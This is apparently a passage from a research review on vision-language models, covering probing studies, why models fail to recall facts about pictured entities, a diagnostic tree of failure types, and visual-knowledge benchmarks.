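Other studies find that information does get lost. MMVP and the reconstruction tests by Li and colleagues point to losses in the encoder and the connector. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, SigLIP, held less visual information after it was trained as part of the full model. The language model partly made up for the loss, but it did worse than the original SigLIP on three of six tasks, including separating objects from their background. Visual information increased through the language model's early layers and then declined.

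Training one part of a model at a time is another way to find which part limits its performance. *Position* (2025) did this with a 7B Qwen2.5-VL model and got substantial gains only when it updated the vision encoder. Training only the connector or the language model hardly helped. The paper concludes that the encoder was the bottleneck, but the gains didn't carry over to tasks with a different visual style, so the encoder may have memorized patterns from the training tasks instead of learning to see better.

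Yao and colleagues, by contrast, improved perception scores by training only the language model, so the weak link seems to depend on the task.

### Decodable but not usable

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) directly tested whether models use what a probe can decode. Each question marks a point or shape in one image and asks which of four candidates in a second image matches it, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. One probe read from the answer position, and the other was given the locations of the marked item and the candidates.

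| What the model has to match | Model's answer | Probe at the answer position | Probe given the locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a shape | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| The same point in two pictures of one scene | 77% | 80% | About 86% |
| The same part of two different objects | 44% | 43% | About 60% |

For exact copies, a probe could often decode the correct answer from the activation at the answer position even when the model got it wrong. Adjusting for the model's bias toward certain answer letters didn't close this gap between the probe and the model. Zhang then removed the part of the activation that the probe used and, separately, doubled or quadrupled it. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the model's output didn't depend on the information in that form.

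The probe that was given the locations scored perfectly, but this is weak evidence about the model because the matching shapes were identical pixel for pixel. Shahgir and colleagues had linked a similar gap to shapes without names, but Zhang found that the gap between the answer-position probe's score and the model's was almost the same for shapes with and without names, although both scored higher when the shapes had names.

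Matching parts of different objects failed at an earlier stage. The visual tokens contained useful information, but no more of it reached the answer position than the model's answers showed. Zhang trained 32 heads that compare the two images, leaving the encoder unchanged, and accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2%, so the visual tokens must have held information that the model could learn to use. However, training random heads in the same layers raised accuracy to 67.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the right heads.

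A probe can also succeed when the evidence is too weak to justify changing the answer. Suppose a probe is trained on equal numbers of four-legged and five-legged animals, and an activation makes five legs three times as likely as four in that set. The probe will answer "five" and be right 75% of the time. A model that also accounts for how rare five-legged animals are should still answer "four". This explanation fits weak probes better than the near-perfect ones for color in the banana study.

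Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. In the banana study, InternVL2 favored the pictured color for 58% of images at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion. Qwen2-VL improved from 75% at 7 billion to 96% at 72 billion, and its remaining failures still showed no sign of weaker encoding.

Vankadaru and DuTell had no access to the activations of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so they could test only how these models answered. These models also followed the image less often when it was blurred or noisy. They kept the image's answer in 83% to 91% of cases when shown only the unexpected object, compared with 30% to 51% when shown a random crop of the same size. They clearly used the object when they answered correctly, but researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether they had also registered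 it when they answered wrongly.

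## Naming the object for the model: recognition, recall and missing facts

A model can see a moth clearly and still be wrong about where the species lives, because the picture doesn't show that. To answer, the model has to identify the moth and then recall where that species lives. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the second step depends on the first.

When a model wrongly answers a question about a moth in a picture, researchers can check whether it knows the fact by asking again with the moth's name in the question, such as "What area is the pale tussock moth native to?" If the model now answers correctly, it had the fact, but either misidentified the moth or couldn't get from the picture to the fact. If it still fails, it probably lacks the fact, though it may have misidentified the moth too.

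### The same entity, pictured and named

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, also had each model name the subject of the picture. Their dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two questions about each. They kept only the entities that a model named correctly, then asked each question in two forms, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?"

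| | Entities the model could name | Right answers, entity pictured | Right answers, entity named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B with CLIP | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

All five models did worse with the picture, by 4.3 to 17.7 points. Misidentification can't explain much of this, since the models had already named every entity. When asked for someone's spouse or parent, they often gave the name of the person in the picture, as if they had stopped after identifying that person. Some pictures helped, though. For example, a French national team shirt suggests that the player speaks French.

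The gap applies only to entities that the models could name. LLaVA-1.5 7B named 6% of the subjects in PopVQA and Qwen2-VL named about 20%, so these models failed at the first step for most pictures.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, selected their questions more strictly. They kept a question only if the model identified the pictured thing, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and failed when an uninformative image, such as random pixels, replaced the picture. Seven older models averaged 84.7% accuracy when given only the name and 42.1% when given only the picture.

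This selection probably exaggerates the gap. The selection round used the version of each question that names the entity, so a model that got the answer right by luck is likely to repeat it when it sees the same words again. The version with only a picture had no such advantage. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the result for handwritten digits. Models solved 98.7% of sums like "5 + 17", but only 31.3% when the first number was a picture of a digit they could identify. These sums don't require facts about the world, so the difficulty seems to lie in using what the model has recognized, whatever the second step is.

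### Whether recognition comes too late

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, propose that a VLM can fail to recall facts about a pictured object because it identifies the object too late in its sequence of layers. When a language model reads "Perito Moreno Glacier", its early layers retrieve facts about the glacier at the position of the name, and later layers carry the relevant fact to the answer. When a VLM gets a picture of the glacier instead, it may not identify the glacier until the middle layers, which come after the early layers that would have retrieved "Argentina".

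The researchers tested 14 VLMs on 1,000 questions each, again using only entities that the VLM had identified. They compared each VLM's answers with those of a text-only model that was given the entity's name. Where possible, the text-only model was the one the VLM had been built from. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures, though for four of them the difference was only 2 to 4 points. The table shows seven models, with and without a prompt to reason before answering.

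| | Named | Pictured | Named, with reasoning | Pictured, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral 12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

The models with large gaps processed pictures differently. In three LLaVA-type models, probes could not reliably identify the entity until the middle or late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no gap, probes succeeded from the start. But these probes read the positions of the question's words, not the visual tokens, so a low score in an early layer means only that the identity hadn't reached those positions yet. The visual tokens might already have contained it.

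For each LLaVA-type model, Venhoff and colleagues also took 100 questions that the VLM had got wrong and its original language model had got right. They copied the early-layer output that the language model produced when given the name into the VLM. This fixed 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they copied it to random positions. However, the copied output may already have contained the fact as well as the identity.

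A more direct test of lateness is to feed what the VLM computes about the image in later layers back into earlier ones. If timing were the only problem, this should help a lot, but it fixed only 13% of the errors.

Cohen and colleagues found more evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, they froze the visual tokens at one of the first five layers, so that later layers couldn't process them further. The models could still name some of the entities, so the information needed to identify these was available early. If late recognition causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for these entities, but it was 18 points in both models, compared with 15 and 17 points for the rest. The models also knew more about the entities they recognized early, so as a share of the score when given the name, the loss was slightly smaller for them (41% and 44%, against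 44% and 50%).

A different delay could still be responsible, because the entity's identity may be available early in the visual tokens but reach the answer late, which would leave few layers for recalling the fact. Cohen and colleagues swapped one picture's visual tokens for another's at different layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B and checked which entity the model named. Swaps before about layer 20 of 32 usually changed the name to the new entity, so the model was still relying on its visual tokens until then.

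### Having the model name the entity first

If the problem is that the model identifies the object too late in its layers, writing the name down should help, because the model then processes the name as text from the first layer onward. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting models to work out what the picture showed before answering. Pixtral Large's score on pictured entities rose from 56% to 71%, close to the 72% its language model reached when given the name and the same kind of prompt. LLaVA-1.5 13B gained 9 points, but the 7B version lost one. They note that reasoning often made the 7B model's responses less structured.

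Late recognition can't explain all of these gains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost no gap, yet it gained 15 points, as many as Pixtral Large. Gemma 3 12B had no gap and gained 6 points. Reasoning also helped the text-only models, by 1 to 7 points. Asking a model to write only the name before it answers would separate the benefit of naming from the benefit of reasoning in general.

### A tree of tests

Vo and colleagues combined these tests into a procedure that labels every question with one outcome. They applied it to four open models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The questions came from PopVQA and from a set about plants and animals photographed for iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. The procedure has four steps:

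1. **Recognition:** The model has to say yes when asked whether the picture shows the right entity, and no to three wrong names of the same general type, such as other mammals. If it makes any mistake, the model hasn't recognized the entity.
2. **Visual evidence:** The researchers took pictures that the model had recognized and gradually degraded them with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. If the model stopped recognizing the entity, they labeled the first such picture a visual-evidence failure. Recognition failures on undamaged pictures are unknown entities.
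3. **Answer:** If the model recognized the entity and answered the original question correctly, the outcome is success.
4. **Access to the fact:** If the answer was wrong, the researchers asked again with the name in the question and the picture still present. A right answer now means an unrecallable fact, and another wrong one means an unknown fact.

The model that mistook Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City would stop at the first step, and its failure would be classed as an unknown entity. The model that recognized the moth but placed it in North America would continue to the fourth step.

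The table leaves out visual-evidence failures because the researchers created them deliberately. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the four models.

| | Plants and animals | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4% to 26.4% | 9.2% to 22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7% to 63.8% | 36.8% to 37.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0% to 21.3% | 14.4% to 21.0% |
| Success | At most 20.8% | At most 34.9% |

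By this count, missing facts are the most common problem, especially for plants and animals. Failures that disappear once the question includes the entity's name are also common.

### What the labels can hide

The recognition test is easier than naming, mainly because the wrong names are picked at random from a broad group. A model shown a roe deer might have to reject an otter, a bat and a wolf, which it could do without being able to tell a roe deer from a fallow deer. Guessing isn't a serious problem, since a model that flips a coin for each of the four questions passes 1 time in 16.

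Suppose the model misidentifies the roe deer as a fallow deer and gives the fallow deer's lifespan. If it gives the right lifespan once the question names the roe deer, the tree classifies the failure as an unrecallable fact, although the model recalled a fact about the wrong animal. If it still gives a wrong lifespan, the tree classifies the failure as an unknown fact. The model does lack that fact, but the label hides the misidentification. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the recognition check despite identifying the object too coarsely.

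Other errors bias the count in the opposite direction. A model that gets each of the four yes/no questions right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would fail the recognition test on 19% of entities (1 − 0.95⁴). The tree also has no check for whether the model knew the fact about an entity it failed to recognize, so some of the unknown entities probably involve missing facts too.

"Unrecallable fact" is the least certain label, because rewording a question can be enough to change the answer. A model that has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without the name, would fail with the picture and then succeed with the name on 16% of questions (0.8 × 0.2). That is within the range in the table, even though naming had no effect. Counting the opposite cases, where the model was right with the picture but wrong with the name, would show how much of this is chance. Cohen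 and colleagues' gap is less affected because it compares averages, in which changes in both directions cancel out.

The choice of questions also raised the share of missing facts. Vo and colleagues removed yes/no and either-or questions, along with every question that any of the four models could answer when a blank white image replaced the picture. This left 4,863 of the 6,300 PopVQA questions and 2,116 of the 4,400 questions about plants and animals. The filtering reduces correct guesses, but facts that are easy to guess are often facts that models know well, so the remaining questions are harder than the ones people usually ask.

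### Predicting the failure and choosing the help

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each step of the tree from the model's activations before it wrote an answer. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a probe ranks the true cases above the others. A random ranking scores roughly the share of cases that are true, so each prediction has a different baseline.

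| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognizes the entity | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether a recognition failure came from image damage | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model answers correctly after recognizing the entity | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether a wrong answer reflects an unknown or an unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because the probe only had to distinguish artificially damaged pictures from ordinary ones. The third row is more useful because it shows that the activations contain information about whether the model's upcoming answer will be right. The probe also did better there than the best method that used the finished answer (56.2).

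The last prediction was barely better than chance. Ashok and colleagues reported over 92% accuracy for their probes on LLaVA, but their task was easier. It was to predict whether the model would fail on a question about a fact it had stored, which is closer to the third row. Distinguishing a fact the model lacks from one it can't retrieve still requires repeating the question with the object's name.

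The researchers then used the predictions to choose one of four kinds of help, with GPT-5 as the helper:

- For damaged images, GPT-5 generated a repaired picture.
- For unknown entities, it named and briefly described the entity.
- For unrecallable facts, the tested model identified the entity itself, and GPT-5 put that name into the question.
- For unknown facts, GPT-5 supplied a short piece of relevant evidence.

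The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points for every model on both question sets. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 6.3% to 45.6% on plants and animals, and Gemma 3 went from 31.0% to 63.9% on PopVQA.

Much of this gain came from GPT-5's knowledge. Help with unknown facts contributed the most in most cases, and a short piece of evidence about where a moth lives may contain the answer. Some of the gain also came from repairing pictures that the researchers had damaged. The main comparison is with no help, so it doesn't show how much the choice of help mattered. Giving GPT-5's evidence with every question might have worked as well. Help with facts that are stored in the model but that it fails to recall is the most informative, because it adds no outside knowledge, and it contributed a smaller part of the gain.

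### Newer models that reason before answering

Min and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November 2026. They used ViQuAE, a set of 1,257 questions about pictured entities, to test four models that reason at length before they answer: Muse Glimmer 30B, Gemma 4 12B and two Qwen models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On average, the models had misidentified the entity in 76.3% of their wrong answers, and 84.9% of those errors disappeared when the question named the entity. Naming therefore fixed roughly 65% of all errors (0.763 × 0.849). In Vo and colleagues' tree, it fixed at most about 36% of the wrong answers that followed recognition.

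The two studies define recognition differently. Min and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Luna, read the tested model's written reasoning and check which entity it had identified. The tested model had to produce the name itself, whereas Vo and colleagues gave the name in a yes/no question. A model that mistakes a roe deer for a fallow deer would fail at recognition in the first study but could pass in the second.

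The questions and models also differ. The facts in ViQuAE must have been fairly easy for these models, since the models usually knew them once given the entity's name. Because these models write out their reasoning, they often name the entity before trying to recall facts about it, as Venhoff and colleagues' prompt encouraged older models to do. This should reduce recall failures and leave misidentification as a larger share of the errors. The results are therefore compatible, and whether recognition or missing facts cause more errors depends largely on how obscure the facts are compared with the entities.

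The two steps are less strictly ordered than the two-hop description implies. Qwen3.5-9B named 41.6% of the entities in the ViQuAE test pictures but correctly answered 55.9% of the factual questions about them. So for at least 14% of the questions, it must have answered correctly without being able to name the entity when asked. Some of these answers were probably guesses. Others may have come from partial recognition, as when a model confuses two Chinese palaces and still gets the country right.

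Min and colleagues tested what helps a model recognize something by adding a sentence to its reasoning just before its first wrong guess. A distinctive detail, such as the keys beside Saint Peter, raised accuracy by 13.3 points compared with adding nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. But the researchers had kept only details that let GPT-6 Luna name the entity without seeing the picture. The experiment therefore shows that models can use a strong clue once they have it in words, but it doesn't show that they would have found the clue by looking more carefully.

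Training gives some direct evidence that recognition limits factual answers. Rewarding two small Qwen3.5 models for mentioning such details improved their recognition. It also raised their average scores across three sets of factual questions by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training covered only identification.

### Benchmarks of visual knowledge

Some benchmarks separate the two steps on a larger scale. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, wrote 500 questions about images, each with a text-only version that says what the image shows. They measure the loss from having to use the image as

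relative degradation = (score on text questions − score on image questions) / (score on text questions)

A model that scores 80% on the text questions and 60% on the image questions has a relative degradation of 25%. Wang and colleagues use the text score to measure the language side and the degradation to measure the visual side. But the degradation also includes cases where the model identifies the entity but can't recall the fact when shown a picture. Since the benchmark doesn't ask the model to name the entity, it can't separate those cases from misidentification.

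*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests only naming. It has 3,500 questions about what a picture shows, and answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. It excludes pictures containing text that would help with the answer. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 47.4%, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 36.8% and GPT-5.2 with 28.0%. These scores exclude pictures of people, whom several models refuse to identify.

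Scores have risen since then. By October 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference listed four models scoring between 49.4% and 58.1% on *WorldVQA*, though at least some of the figures it collects come from the companies that make the models.

The researchers dropped every question that five leading models all answered correctly, then removed some of the remaining easy ones, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that models fail to name half of the things people photograph. For 28% of the final questions, none of the five gave a correct answer. Models did better on sports and brands than on nature, where they often gave a general answer such as "flower". That answer is accurate as perception, but the model hasn't linked the flower's appearance to its specific name.

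Facts newer than a model's training data are a separate problem. *Worldwide LiveVQA* (2026) tested 15 models on recent visual knowledge, and without a search tool they did little better than guessing. With search, accuracy in English was nearly double that in other languages. Training a model on the new facts improved its recall, but rewording the question, or rotating or flipping the picture, could make the model fail again.
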